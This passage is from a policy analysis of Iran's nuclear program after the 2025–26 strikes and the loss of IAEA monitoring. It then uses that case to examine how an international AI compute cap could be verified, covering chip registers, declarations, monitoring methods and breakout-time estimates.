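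Letting the inspectors back in would not fully repair that record. If they found 400 kilograms, the missing 41 would be almost exactly one bomb's worth by the IAEA's measure. Iran could say that the bombing had destroyed or buried it, and this might be true. The longer the gap lasts, the more opportunity Iran has to move some of the material, and the harder it will be to tell a loss from a diversion.

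The IAEA has a best guess about where the uranium is but no means of checking it. In March 2026 Grossi said the agency believed a significant amount was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. In July he said it believed the stocks were still at Iran's nuclear facilities, according to Sputnik's *IAEA Believes Enriched Uranium Stockpiles Stored at Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2026). On November 18 he said the IAEA could not determine the uranium's location or condition without access.

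The agency knows even less about the enrichment plant that Iran declared on June 12, 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel attacked that morning. In a confidential report of November 13, 2026, the IAEA wrote that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, and that it was "increasingly concerned" at being kept out. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that diplomats believe the plant is in the same Isfahan tunnels. If they and Grossi are both right, Iran may have much of its uranium and a place to enrich it inside one mountain. Iran could then move the uranium to the centrifuges entirely underground, hiding one of the few preparations that satellites might otherwise detect. But nobody has publicly shown that the plant holds any working centrifuges.

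### Iran's reasons for refusing

In September, Iran called normal inspections while it was under attack "materially impracticable", according to *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026), a report by Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV. In November, it told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while President Trump was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities. It promised to resume its safeguards obligations in full once "legal and actual conditions" allowed. Its envoy, Reza Najafi, argued that holding Iran responsible for the lost monitoring would blame the victim, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

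Iran is also concerned that the United States, which sits on the IAEA's Board, would learn what the inspectors found. It says it has no "solid guarantee" that the information would not be used for further attacks. The United States has strengthened this argument by offering up to $20 million for information on the nuclear program.

This argument is serious because the uranium's best protection is that nobody is sure where it is, and an inspection would reveal its location. A government with no plans for a bomb might still want to protect its most valuable bargaining chip. But a government secretly building one would make the same argument, so refusing inspections is weak evidence of intent either way.

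The four Western governments call Iran's denial of access "stonewalling" and cite Grossi's view that no technical obstacle prevents a visit. In October Grossi told the Security Council that Iran was legally obliged to grant access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). He may be right about the law, but a legal obligation does not reduce the risk that Iran describes.

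Iran's security argument is weaker for the undamaged facilities, since their locations are already known and inspectors visited many of them in late 2025. IAEA chief Grossi also told reporters on November 18 that Tehran was linking the inspectors' return to a wider deal, which suggests that Iran is also using access as leverage. The agency has proposed "incremental steps", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Iran's response to a modest first step, such as letting inspectors return to the undamaged sites, would be better evidence of its motives than its refusal to open everything.

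### What intelligence has added

Without inspectors, governments depend on satellites, intercepted messages and informants, which have produced some evidence of rebuilding. Zimmt writes that in the months after June 2025 Iran worked to restore part of its enrichment capability at Fordow, which the bombing had not completely destroyed, and at Pickaxe Mountain, an underground complex near Natanz where it sped up construction.

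In July 2026, during the second war, The Wall Street Journal reported that Iran had concentrated centrifuges at Pickaxe Mountain and that Israel had tracked the move. Ynet's *Iran’s Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026), which relays the report, adds that some American officials thought Iran was trying to keep the equipment out of reach of American strikes. Israel could evidently still follow some of Iran's most sensitive equipment, which partly makes up for the loss of inspectors, but the tracking did not show what Iran meant to do with the centrifuges.

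The same article relays a New York Times report that American agencies believed Mojtaba Khamenei, Ali's son and successor, was far more interested in nuclear weapons than his father had been, according to people familiar with the intelligence. The agencies thought he saw less value in a crude device and wanted a warhead that Iran could eventually mount on a long-range missile.

That is a marked change from the assessments of 2025, when the agencies described a supreme leader under pressure to approve a bomb. But the new finding is about what Mojtaba wants, and the agencies did not report that he had ordered anything. The officials also cautioned that much of the intelligence about his views dated from before the war, when his father still made the decisions. The Times noted that the finding could help justify escalation, which Trump was meeting his advisers to discuss that evening. Montgomery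 found that American warnings can follow American policy, which is a reason to treat this one with care.

If the assessment is right, a leader who insisted on a missile warhead would give other governments more time to notice. He could still settle for a cruder device in an emergency.

### Who can give the order

The decision formally belongs to Mojtaba Khamenei, who took over in March 2026, but it is unclear how much he decides in practice. An Israeli strike wounded him on February 28, and he has not appeared in public since. On October 31 his official website reported a meeting with Iran's military chiefs, but Isfahani (2026), in *Iran's ayatollah pushes the nuclear limits*, points out that the report gave no date, place or photograph. Isfahani, who works for an Iranian opposition group, thinks the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force, effectively ran the country at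 the height of the war. Zimmt says more cautiously that they play a significant role in the current leadership.

This makes the intelligence problem harder. In 2025 American agencies could focus on whether one man had changed his mind, and they had studied his habits for decades. Now an order might come from Mojtaba, from commanders acting in his name, or from a bargain between them, so a source who knew only Mojtaba's views might miss it.

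His father's religious ruling still stands, at least formally. AFP's *China and Russia oppose change to Iran's nuclear doctrine* reported on November 21 that officials continued to cite it and that Mojtaba had issued no decree overturning it. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said that the nuclear doctrine had not changed and that Russia and China opposed changing it. The next day, *Could Iran legalize nuclear bombs?* (Goldberg, 2026) reported a senior Iranian general's remark that religious rulings on nuclear weapons could change.

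Other officials have been preparing the public for that possibility. On October 30, Mohammad Javad Haj-Aliakbari, who chairs the council that nominates Friday prayer leaders, called revising the doctrine "a national demand" and urged the authorities to send the supreme leader a proposal. Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, confirmed that the leadership was discussing the question but said that "no new decision has been made yet," according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's political, religious leaders shift positions to support nuclear weapons*.

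Isfahani considers three explanations for these statements: that Iran is bluffing, that it is dropping an old restriction so that it can offer to restore it in negotiations, or that it is introducing a new policy in stages. He favors the third. He cites the sermon, petitions in parliament and missiles that Iran fired in March toward Diego Garcia, an island base about 4,000 kilometers away, although Iran had long claimed to observe a 2,000-kilometer limit. RFE/RL's Armenian service reported that a Guards spokesman said on November 7 that Iran was still extending its missiles' range. But none of this rules out bargaining. A government that wanted concessions for keeping the old restriction would first have to persuade others that it was about to abandon it, and longer-range missiles are also useful with conventional warheads.

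### The argument inside Iran

Supporters of a bomb argue that hedging failed. In October 2025 Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to the supreme leader, said that if he could return to his time as defense minister, he would favor building one. The number of legislators signing letters on the issue had also grown, from 39 in October 2024 to 71 in September 2025, and the second letter called outright for nuclear weapons. After the ceasefire of April 2026, one member of parliament argued that Iran had already suffered the consequences of building a bomb and should finish building it.

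Mostafa Najafi, a commentator close to the Guards, makes the most direct case against staying at the threshold. He argues that the ability to build a bomb does not deter anyone and may invite an attack by alarming enemies before the state can defend itself. Iran's experience since 2025 fits this argument well.

The opponents are a mixed group. President Masoud Pezeshkian and former president Hassan Rouhani support keeping the program peaceful. Mohammad-Reza Naqdi, a hardliner and senior Guards adviser, argues that nuclear weapons do not protect the countries that have them, and lists ten attacks on nuclear-armed states. Zimmt replies that such weapons may still deter attacks that threaten a regime's survival, the kind Iran's leaders fear most. Several of Naqdi's examples, such as attacks on American troops abroad, are irrelevant.

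A stronger objection is that Iran might not survive an attempt to build a bomb. Abdolrasool Divsallar, a researcher at a UN disarmament institute, argued in September 2025 that a state needs enough conventional strength to buy time while it assembles its first bomb. Iran lacks that strength, allies that would fight for it, and good intelligence about what would provoke Israel. Its enemies have shown that they can penetrate its program and are willing to bomb it. Divsallar expected Iran's military leaders to conclude that they would lose the race between breakout and detection.

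The war has also given the opponents a new argument. Iran took control of the Strait of Hormuz, through which Gulf states export their oil, and found that it could hurt the world economy. Rezaei called the strait more important than "dozens of atomic bombs". If Iran's leaders believe that, they have less need for a nuclear deterrent. They may also feel safer taking risks because, according to Zimmt, surviving has made them more confident.

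Others want Iran to leave the NPT and stay ambiguous about its nuclear program. The reformist newspaper *Shargh* warned that Iraq had tried ambiguity after 1991 and that the resulting suspicion led to the American invasion. Iraq turned out to have no active weapons program, so the example is also a warning to governments trying to judge Iran's intentions.

Zimmt concludes that Iran had not settled the debate as of August. He acknowledges that some of those urging restraint, particularly officials, may be covering for secret work, but thinks at least part of the disagreement is genuine. Rezaei's and Araghchi's statements suggest that the debate was still open in the autumn, though they could also be cover for secret work.

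### Whether force created the intent

Many of the Iranians who now want a bomb cite the attacks. The analyst Mohammad Ali Shabani told The New York Times that Khamenei's policy meant Iranians "paid for a bomb they didn't have". Sina Toossi, of the Center for International Policy in Washington, said that advocates of restraint now struggle to explain what Iran gained from it, and that new strikes could strengthen the case for building the weapons Washington wants to prevent.

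There is good evidence that the attacks changed the debate, but it is less clear that they changed decision-makers' minds. Calls for a bomb were already growing in 2024, after Iran's allies suffered heavy losses. American intelligence about Mojtaba's interest in nuclear weapons also largely predates the 2026 war, so the war can hardly have created that interest. But by killing Ali Khamenei, who had held back, the war may have brought to power a leader who wants the bomb more, and the strike's planners had reason to consider who would succeed him.

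The argument for force is that intent matters much less without the means to act on it. In early June 2025 Iran had three working enrichment plants. Now its plants are damaged, it has fewer centrifuges, and its enemies have attacked twice. Even if more Iranian leaders want a bomb, they may be further from getting one.

That is probably true, but the margin is uncertain. The strikes were much better suited to destroying an industry than to removing the few hundred centrifuges and 44 kilograms of uranium that one bomb would require. They also led Iran to shut out the inspectors who could have measured what was left. A longer breakout does not guarantee more warning if detection has also become slower. For instance, if preparation now takes Iran four months but other governments need five to find the site and act, they are worse off than when they needed 51 days and had at least three months.

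Supporters of force also disagree about what to do next. Isfahani wants to destroy the regime, on the grounds that its leaders see death as a victory and so cannot be deterred. Zimmt wants to convince them that a breakout would endanger the regime's survival. Zimmt's reading of the leadership is more plausible, because Ali Khamenei held back for years, probably for fear of war. The Iranians who want a bomb also want it mainly as a deterrent to keep the regime alive, which would be of little use to people who welcomed destruction.

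But Zimmt's policy works only if Iran's leaders expect to be safer without a bomb than while building one. Two attacks in nine months have made that harder to believe. In 2026, Trump and Pezeshkian signed a memorandum in which Iran reaffirmed that it would not acquire nuclear weapons. That might have helped, but each side soon accused the other of violating the memorandum. Mojtaba said he had approved it but disagreed with it in principle.

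## Where the Iranian case carries over to AI and where it does not

Governments that agreed to limit AI training would have to judge one another's intentions from chips and data centers, much as they have judged Iran's from centrifuges and uranium. They could borrow much from nuclear inspection. But the best evidence about Iran's intentions came from its work on the bomb itself, and AI has no obvious equivalent to that work.

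### What a compute cap would limit

Developers train an AI model by running an enormous number of calculations on specialized chips. They measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. A compute cap would limit how many operations anyone may use to train a model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, notes that a limit could apply to processing speed instead. Either way, inspectors would have to monitor every group of chips large enough to exceed the limit.

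A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), sets the threshold for monitoring a training run at 10²² operations, which 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips could complete in about a week. The drafters would have preferred to limit what models can do, but settled on computing power as an available proxy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise calls limits on large runs imprecise. A large run might turn out to be safe, and an agreement might also have to cover later training and the use of finished models.

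A cap on training runs would leave the chips legal. Their owners would need them to run existing models for customers and to do permitted research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the example of a company that cuts its work on more capable models from 66 to 20 percent of its computing and devotes 51 percent to customers. If the company kept all its chips, it could later switch them back to developing more capable models.

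Some owners would keep that option on purpose, which is lawful AI hedging. A government might do this because it expects the agreement to collapse, suspects a rival of cheating, or wants something to trade in the next round of talks. Nuclear hedgers have had much the same motives.

### No binding cap so far

No compute cap appears to bind any state in December 2026. The European Union's AI Act uses a compute threshold to decide which models carry extra duties, but it doesn't forbid training runs above it. The United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In November they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Britain hopes to negotiate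 a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The compact's four guardrails, listed in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial use, but don't limit computing power.

The leading companies' proposals have moved away from compute caps. In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for slower AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) listed coordination with authoritarian governments as the third of three steps and acknowledged that it would be difficult to verify. President Trump promptly rejected a slowdown (Hsiao, 2026, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*). In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation but called a pause "infeasible and undesirable". The outline would let the government block a training run,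 according to a newsletter post (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Amodei now prefers limits on what models can do to limits on computing, because capability limits reward developers for making models safer.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on "pretraining loss", a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's reply, welcomes the idea but describes three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss.

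### Chips and centrifuges

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) compares nuclear and AI inspection in detail. In both, inspectors have to check companies as well as governments, protect secrets, catch well-resourced cheats, and count dual-use items across a whole country. Baker was mainly concerned with whether inspection could work, so extending the comparison to latent capability, and to what it shows about intent, is a further inference.

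*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also compares AI to earlier dual-use technologies and describes uranium as the linchpin of atomic power. But chips are more like centrifuges than uranium, because chips can be reused for many training runs, while a bomb uses up its uranium. Inspectors can count both chips and centrifuges, but they can't tell from a count what the owner plans to do with them.

New chips should be easier to count than Iran's centrifuges were. Iran built its own centrifuges, and the IAEA lost track of them after 2021. But advanced AI chips depend on a few suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently build a secret factory for such chips, so inspectors could follow each new one from the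 factory to a monitored data center.

Chips already in use are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, and attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. The data centers it has identified hold 15 percent of the total, though it looked only for large ones. A party that left chips out of its first declaration could give inspectors a false starting point for years, as Iran did with its uranium.

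The nuclear record is somewhat encouraging. Baker found that early safeguards focused on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones, and that Iraq nearly developed a bomb despite inspections. The stronger system under the Additional Protocol had no known major failure as of 2023. Since the strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones, Baker recommends starting early with an incomplete system for AI. But a strong system works only while a state accepts it, and Iran stopped following the protocol in 2021.

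A trained model is probably the closest thing AI has to enriched uranium. A developer who has trained a model up to the cap has a head start on a more powerful one, just as an operator with reactor fuel has already done most of the work toward bomb material. The draft treaty partly deals with this by prohibiting more than 10²³ operations of further training on models that existed before the agreement. But because a model is a file, its owner could copy it to a secret site and leave the original in place, and an audit would find nothing missing.

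### The missing weaponization step

Even with enough enriched uranium, Iran would have needed months to build a device, which gave other governments time to respond. Some of the work of building a device also had no convincing peaceful purpose. Because this work was separate from enrichment, US agencies could judge in 2007 that Iran had stopped it while continuing to enrich uranium.

A prohibited training run has no separate stage comparable to weaponization. Engineers would use the same chips and much the same code, data and skills as for a permitted run, but continue past the limit. Until they passed it, an observer might see nothing unlawful. This contrast with weaponization is an inference, but Dean and Larsen's attempt to sort a company's computing supports it. They want auditors to separate work that makes models more capable from everything else, but concede that the distinction is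 hard to define crisply and has many edge cases. They think the exact boundary matters little if a company can't use the "everything else" category to make large advances. Section T of the 2015 Iran deal had edge cases too, but it listed some equipment that would have no likely use outside a weapons program.

Reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, is one candidate for the missing step. Developers reward a model for successful answers, and Kaplan notes that models learn to solve science problems and write code this way. The stage resembles weaponization a little, because it turns a raw product into a useful one. But developers also use it to train ordinary commercial assistants, so inspectors could infer almost nothing about intent from seeing it.

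Another candidate is the time a party would need to start using a finished model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research to improve later models. If an agreement required such a wait, inspectors would gain a little time, but a government that had already broken the cap would have no reason to observe the wait.

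Without a weaponization step, most of what outsiders could see before a violation would be weak evidence of intent, as the growth of Iran's uranium stock was. A party that was only hedging would also buy chips, build data centers and hire engineers. An actual order to exceed the cap would be much stronger evidence, but intelligence agencies would have as much trouble detecting one as they had with Khamenei's orders.

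An AI agreement that caps compute would be easier to apply than the NPT once a run exceeds the cap. The NPT doesn't forbid enrichment, so governments have argued for two decades about the purpose of Iran's. A compute cap would make an oversized run itself illegal, so inspectors who found one would not need to prove a motive. The 1946 plan that Acton admired would have made national uranium enrichment illegal in the same way.

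### A real market for computing power

An AI company can point to its customers to explain why it needs so many chips, whereas Iran never named a reactor that needed hundreds of kilograms of 60 percent uranium. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, notes that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is a general-purpose technology, although many writers still find the analogy useful for strategy.

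Dalton and colleagues' compatibility test is weaker for AI because a country with a large AI industry could have enough chips for several prohibited runs, and every chip might have a credible commercial use. Japan, with its real nuclear industry and large plutonium stock, is a better parallel here than Iran.

Civilian demand also makes enforcement expensive. Iran could switch off its centrifuges without losing electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten treat cutting the power to a data center as a reliable last resort when inspectors can't tell what its chips are doing. That would probably work, but it would also cut off the businesses that depend on the data center. Baker expected states to accept less costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons because AI security was a relatively low priority in 2023, but he thought this might change as the risks became more pressing.

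### Companies with their own aims

In 2025, American intelligence focused on whether one man, Ali Khamenei, had ordered a bomb. In AI, by contrast, private companies own many of the most important chips and employ the people who know how to use them, and these companies may not want what their governments want. For example, Amodei called for a slowdown and Trump rejected it.

Evidence that a company is keeping its options open is poor evidence of what its government intends, because a company could break a cap that its government sincerely supported, and a government could take over chips that a company had bought for ordinary business. Baker counts corporate activity among the similarities with nuclear verification, since nuclear inspectors deal with companies too. But the Iranian state ran its own program, so outsiders rarely had to ask whether a centrifuge operator was acting against the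 government's wishes.

Private ownership may also give inspectors better access. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with much the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun doing this. The IAEA had nothing comparable in Iran. Such evaluators might hear of a plan to exceed a cap before the run started, which counting chips could not reveal. Dean and Larsen also propose that companies report how they use their computing in documents that carry legal liability, such as financial disclosures, but they list conspiracies unknown to a company's leaders among the remaining risks. A rival government also seems unlikely to let foreign evaluators work inside its secret laboratory.

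### Algorithms that need less computing

Better centrifuges can enrich uranium faster, but they don't reduce the amount of uranium in a bomb or the separative work needed to enrich it. AI has no similar constant. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computing power, so a fixed cap on computing power would gradually permit more capable models, and a secret project would need fewer chips.

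Better algorithms could defeat the search for hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably detect data centers above 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100 chips) but might miss smaller ones. By the draft treaty's arithmetic, 10,000 of these chips would need about 16 weeks for a run of 10²⁶ operations if they worked together as efficiently as 16 do. If better algorithms reduced the requirement tenfold, 1,000 chips could finish in the same time in a much less conspicuous building. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips would become unworkable before tracking new chips or monitoring declared ones did.

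A growing supply of chips adds to the problem. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival countries. The best permitted models don't improve, while a country that cheats has more computing power to catch up with them as time passes, so other countries have less and less time to respond. In one example, cooperation can last through month 18.9. That number depends on the assumptions and isn't a forecast, but the mechanism is plausible.

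The obvious remedy is to lower the cap as algorithms improve. Baker suggested updating such thresholds, and the draft treaty would have inspectors monitor medium-sized training runs partly to learn about new algorithms. But each change would need agreement and would make some previously lawful chips and expertise more threatening. Iran's 3.67 percent enrichment limit, by contrast, could stay the same for 15 years.

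Limits on loss or capability would avoid some of this, because they apply to the model itself. But inspectors can't measure either by counting chips from outside. They would need access to the model, which a party could hide more easily than a data center. A limit on loss could also miss abilities that a model gained through reinforcement learning, because loss does not depend on that stage.

### What a training run leaves behind

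Years after Iran's old program had ended, inspectors found uranium particles at Turquzabad, even though Iran had scraped the ground there. Computing leaves no comparable residue. A chip used for a prohibited run may look just like one used all year to answer customers' questions. Investigators would have to rely on job logs, electricity and purchase records, saved copies of the model, and employees' recollections.

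Inspectors can also arrange for better records in advance. Koopmanschap and Barten describe cryptographic proofs of what a developer trained, and checks in which inspectors rerun a declared job to verify the declaration. Cameras and power meters could supplement these methods. But all of these methods work only where the owner has admitted inspectors or installed the equipment, whereas uranium dust collects in a secret workshop without the owner's consent.

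Dean and Larsen propose a database of every job a company runs. An entry for a research job would list its owner, the type of chip, the hours used, the code and the data. They argue that the basic version could not withstand determined cheating, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. For a company with a million H100 chips, that would still be 60,000 chips, six times as many as in the smallest data center that satellites can reliably find.

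A good log containing the code and data could show exactly what a developer had trained, whereas uranium particles can't show what anyone used the material for.

Logs are also much easier to destroy than physical evidence. Satellite images showed Iran rebuilding and scraping its site at Parchin over several years, but they would not show a company deleting a file. A gap in the records would be suspicious but, like the rebuilding at Parchin, would not prove a violation.

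The finished model might be the most durable evidence. If a party began using a model far more capable than the cap should allow, others would suspect a prohibited training run. The party could reply, perhaps truthfully, that it had found a better algorithm.

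## Separating lawful AI hedging from preparation for breakout

A state that builds a bomb eventually has to do things that have no peaceful explanation, but a state that breaks a compute cap might not. The other parties would then have little evidence of its intent unless the agreement created some, which it could do by making each party declare in advance what its chips are for. A party that only wanted to keep its options open could easily follow such rules, but one preparing to break out would at some point have to depart from its declarations.

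### Writing the breach into the text

Drafters could define a breach by purpose, by banned activities, by the pattern of a whole program, or by capability. All four tests can be used for AI, but their drawbacks differ from those in the nuclear case.

Purpose is the hardest of these to judge. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), mostly avoids the question. It bans new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. If anyone exceeds these limits without authorization, the other parties may assume that the aim was superintelligence, so an inspector would not have to prove the run's purpose.

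But the draft's article on "Protective Actions" does depend on intent. It lets a party sabotage or attack another's data centers, as a last resort, on credible evidence that the other "imminently intends" to break the rules. The most dangerous decision under the AI agreement, whether to use force, would therefore depend on judging intent, which was the hardest judgment in the Iranian case. It would be safer to let suspicions about intent trigger questions and inspections, and to reserve force for acts that inspectors can establish. The drafters could reply that waiting for such acts would be too late, since they believe a single superintelligence could kill everyone. The strength of that reply depends partly on how quickly a party could finish a forbidden training run.

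Above 10²² operations, the draft allows developers to use only techniques on an approved list, whereas Section T lists the activities it bans. With an approved list, nobody has to foresee every dangerous method, but developers also have to wait for permission to use harmless new ones. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve each run.

A limit on how many chips a party may own would be the simplest capability test. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note that inspectors would only have to collect declarations of ownership and check for undeclared clusters. They could ignore what the chips were doing. But the limit would burden ordinary users. If it were set so that a run of 10²⁶ operations took a full year, a party could own only about 8,000 chips on the assumptions of the worked example below, less than 1 percent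 of China's estimated stock.

Inspectors can use the pattern of a program to decide where to look, but that pattern would make a bad definition of a breach, because no party could be sure in advance that it was complying. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) discusses how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. Training above the cap without authorization meets that standard fairly well, as does failing to declare chips or admit inspectors. The agreement could define those acts as breaches, and inspectors could use everything else to decide how closely to look.

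### Declarations that later conduct can contradict

Under MIRI's draft, each party has 120 days to submit a register of every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, and must update it at least every 90 days. The register gives the location, type, number and network connections of the chips, with serial numbers where available. A party must give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. It must also report each training run above 10²² operations before it starts, with the code, the data and an estimate of the operations. Broken chips count as working until inspectors certify their destruction.

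A register shows what a party has but not what it plans to do with it, so the agreement could also require a forecast of use, such as 70 percent of chips for customers, 20 percent for permitted research and 10 percent in reserve. Iran never had to say in advance what its uranium enriched to 60 percent was for, so there was no earlier statement to compare with its actions. Parties should be free to declare a reserve "in case the agreement fails", because punishing governments that admit to hedging would mainly encourage them to hide it.

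Advance declarations also leave fewer excuses for violations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a catalog of 28 possible checks, proposes that developers register research plans before starting work. If forbidden research then took place, either the reviewers had misclassified it or someone had bypassed the process, and Scher calls bypassing it "itself a flagrant violation".

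Somebody still has to check the declarations. Baker and colleagues borrow the IAEA's distinction between correct and complete declarations. Inspectors would confirm that declared work happened as described, that it accounts for all the computing at known sites, and that there are no hidden sites. The paper describes six largely independent ways to do this:

- Security features inside the chips could log what the chips do. They might eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but parties would have to trust the supplier or replace insecure chips.
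- Network taps could copy the data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared job.
- Power meters and other sensors could show whether the declared jobs add up to the work the chips did.
- Whistleblower programs need no new technology, but depend on how many people know of a violation and how loyal they are.
- Interviews with staff are equally simple, and depend on how well people lie.
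- National intelligence agencies can work without the other party's consent, but third parties have trouble checking what they report.

The three technical methods were not ready in 2025, and Baker and colleagues thought they needed much more development and testing before they could stop a determined state from getting around them. The three methods that rely on people were available, but nobody knew how well they would work.

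Some newer proposals would keep evidence from disappearing before inspectors arrive, as much of it did with the Amad plan. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording a digital fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves a data center. A fingerprint is a short code computed from the data, and any change to the data would change the code. An auditor could later demand the original data and confirm that nobody had altered it. This works only if the owner keeps the data, but a failure to produce it would at least be a clear finding. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya) estimates that taps on a data center's outside connections would add less than 0.01 percent to the site's cost.

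Inspectors could then rerun a sample of the declared jobs. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, suggests that each side do this on computers it trusts and that the two sides compare results. Until recently a mismatch might have meant little, because chips can round numbers differently and give slightly different answers to the same calculation. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows how to predict and exactly reproduce the rounding when running a finished model. For that kind of work, a mismatch would be much better evidence of a false declaration.

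These checks apply only to chips that inspectors know about. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview about a proposed slowdown, about 99 percent of AI computing power sits in large data centers that parties could declare. But one percent of the world's estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips is about 200,000, enough to finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in two weeks if one owner had them all in one place. The danger is smaller if they are spread among many owners, as they probably are, but the parties would need evidence of how they are distributed.

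### A hypothetical breakout

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more, and inspectors visit every 60 days. The time a party needs for a forbidden run is:

time = operations ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's top speed that goes into useful work. At 40 percent utilization, 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, together perform 4 × 10¹⁹ useful operations per second. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. With 10,000 chips, it takes ten times as long.

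| Chips | Time to finish | Inspections during the run |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 29 days | One at most, and possibly none |
| 10,000 | About 290 days | At least four |

In the smaller case, inspectors would arrive when the run was no more than about a fifth complete. In the larger case, the whole run could fit between two visits with a month to spare.

Governments also need time to respond after detection. If they again took two weeks to agree and one week to act, as in the earlier example of diverted uranium, a 60-day interval would mean the response could take up to 81 days. That is soon enough to stop a party with up to about 36,000 chips, but for 100,000 chips the alarm would have to come within about eight days. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates site visits as usable now but notes that they are labor-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Large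 sites would therefore need permanent equipment or resident inspectors, and MIRI's draft requires continuous checks on site.

The 29-day estimate would be better given as a range. In its own arithmetic, MIRI assumes 50 percent utilization and a less precise number format that an H100 can process about twice as fast. On those assumptions, 100,000 chips would need only 12 days.

The margin would also shrink with time. The draft cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for two years, 10,000 chips could match the forbidden model in about 32 days, nearly as fast as 100,000 could when the parties signed. Sites are also growing, with the record for power capacity at a single site doubling every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. An agreement should therefore tie the inspection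 interval to the current breakout estimate instead of fixing a number of days.

A stricter cap would not give foreign governments more warning. At MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations, the party with 100,000 chips could finish a forbidden training run in about seven hours, too quickly for any foreign government to stop it. The resulting model would, however, be much less dangerous than one trained with a hundred times as much computing.

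### Grading the signs

The table grades signs that inspectors might find. The grades are inferences from the Iranian case and the verification proposals, and no agreement has adopted them.

| Sign | Grade | Possible lawful reason | Reassurance the party could offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chips go to a declared site and serve customers | Innocent | Ordinary business | An updated register |
| Researchers train a small model for medical diagnosis | Innocent | Permitted research | None needed |
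| A party owns more chips than its customers use | Ambiguous | Expected growth, or an admitted reserve | Switch off the surplus and let inspectors confirm it |
| A company has empty data-center buildings and reserved power | Ambiguous | Long construction times | Show contracts and delivery dates |
| An operator installs faster links between chips that serve customers | Ambiguous | Better service | Accept a limit on the speed of the links |
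| A permitted run contains an unfamiliar training method | Ambiguous | An independent discovery | Pause the run and submit the method for review |
| A model performs better than its declared training would explain | Ambiguous | Poor forecasting by the inspectors | Admit outside testers and open the training records |
| Someone disables monitoring equipment on purpose | Nearly single-use | Protection of an unrelated secret | Restore it and account for the gap |
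| A developer trains above the cap without authorization | Single-use | None | Stop the run and hand over the model and records |

Fast links are on the list because training with 2025 methods needed much more communication between chips than running a finished model did. Better-than-expected performance is a weak sign because, as Scher notes, nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities from the resources that went into it. A surprising test result can therefore justify an investigation but not decide its outcome. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, recommends satellite images as an independent check on construction. The images could show whether a building is going up on schedule, but not what its owner will do with it.

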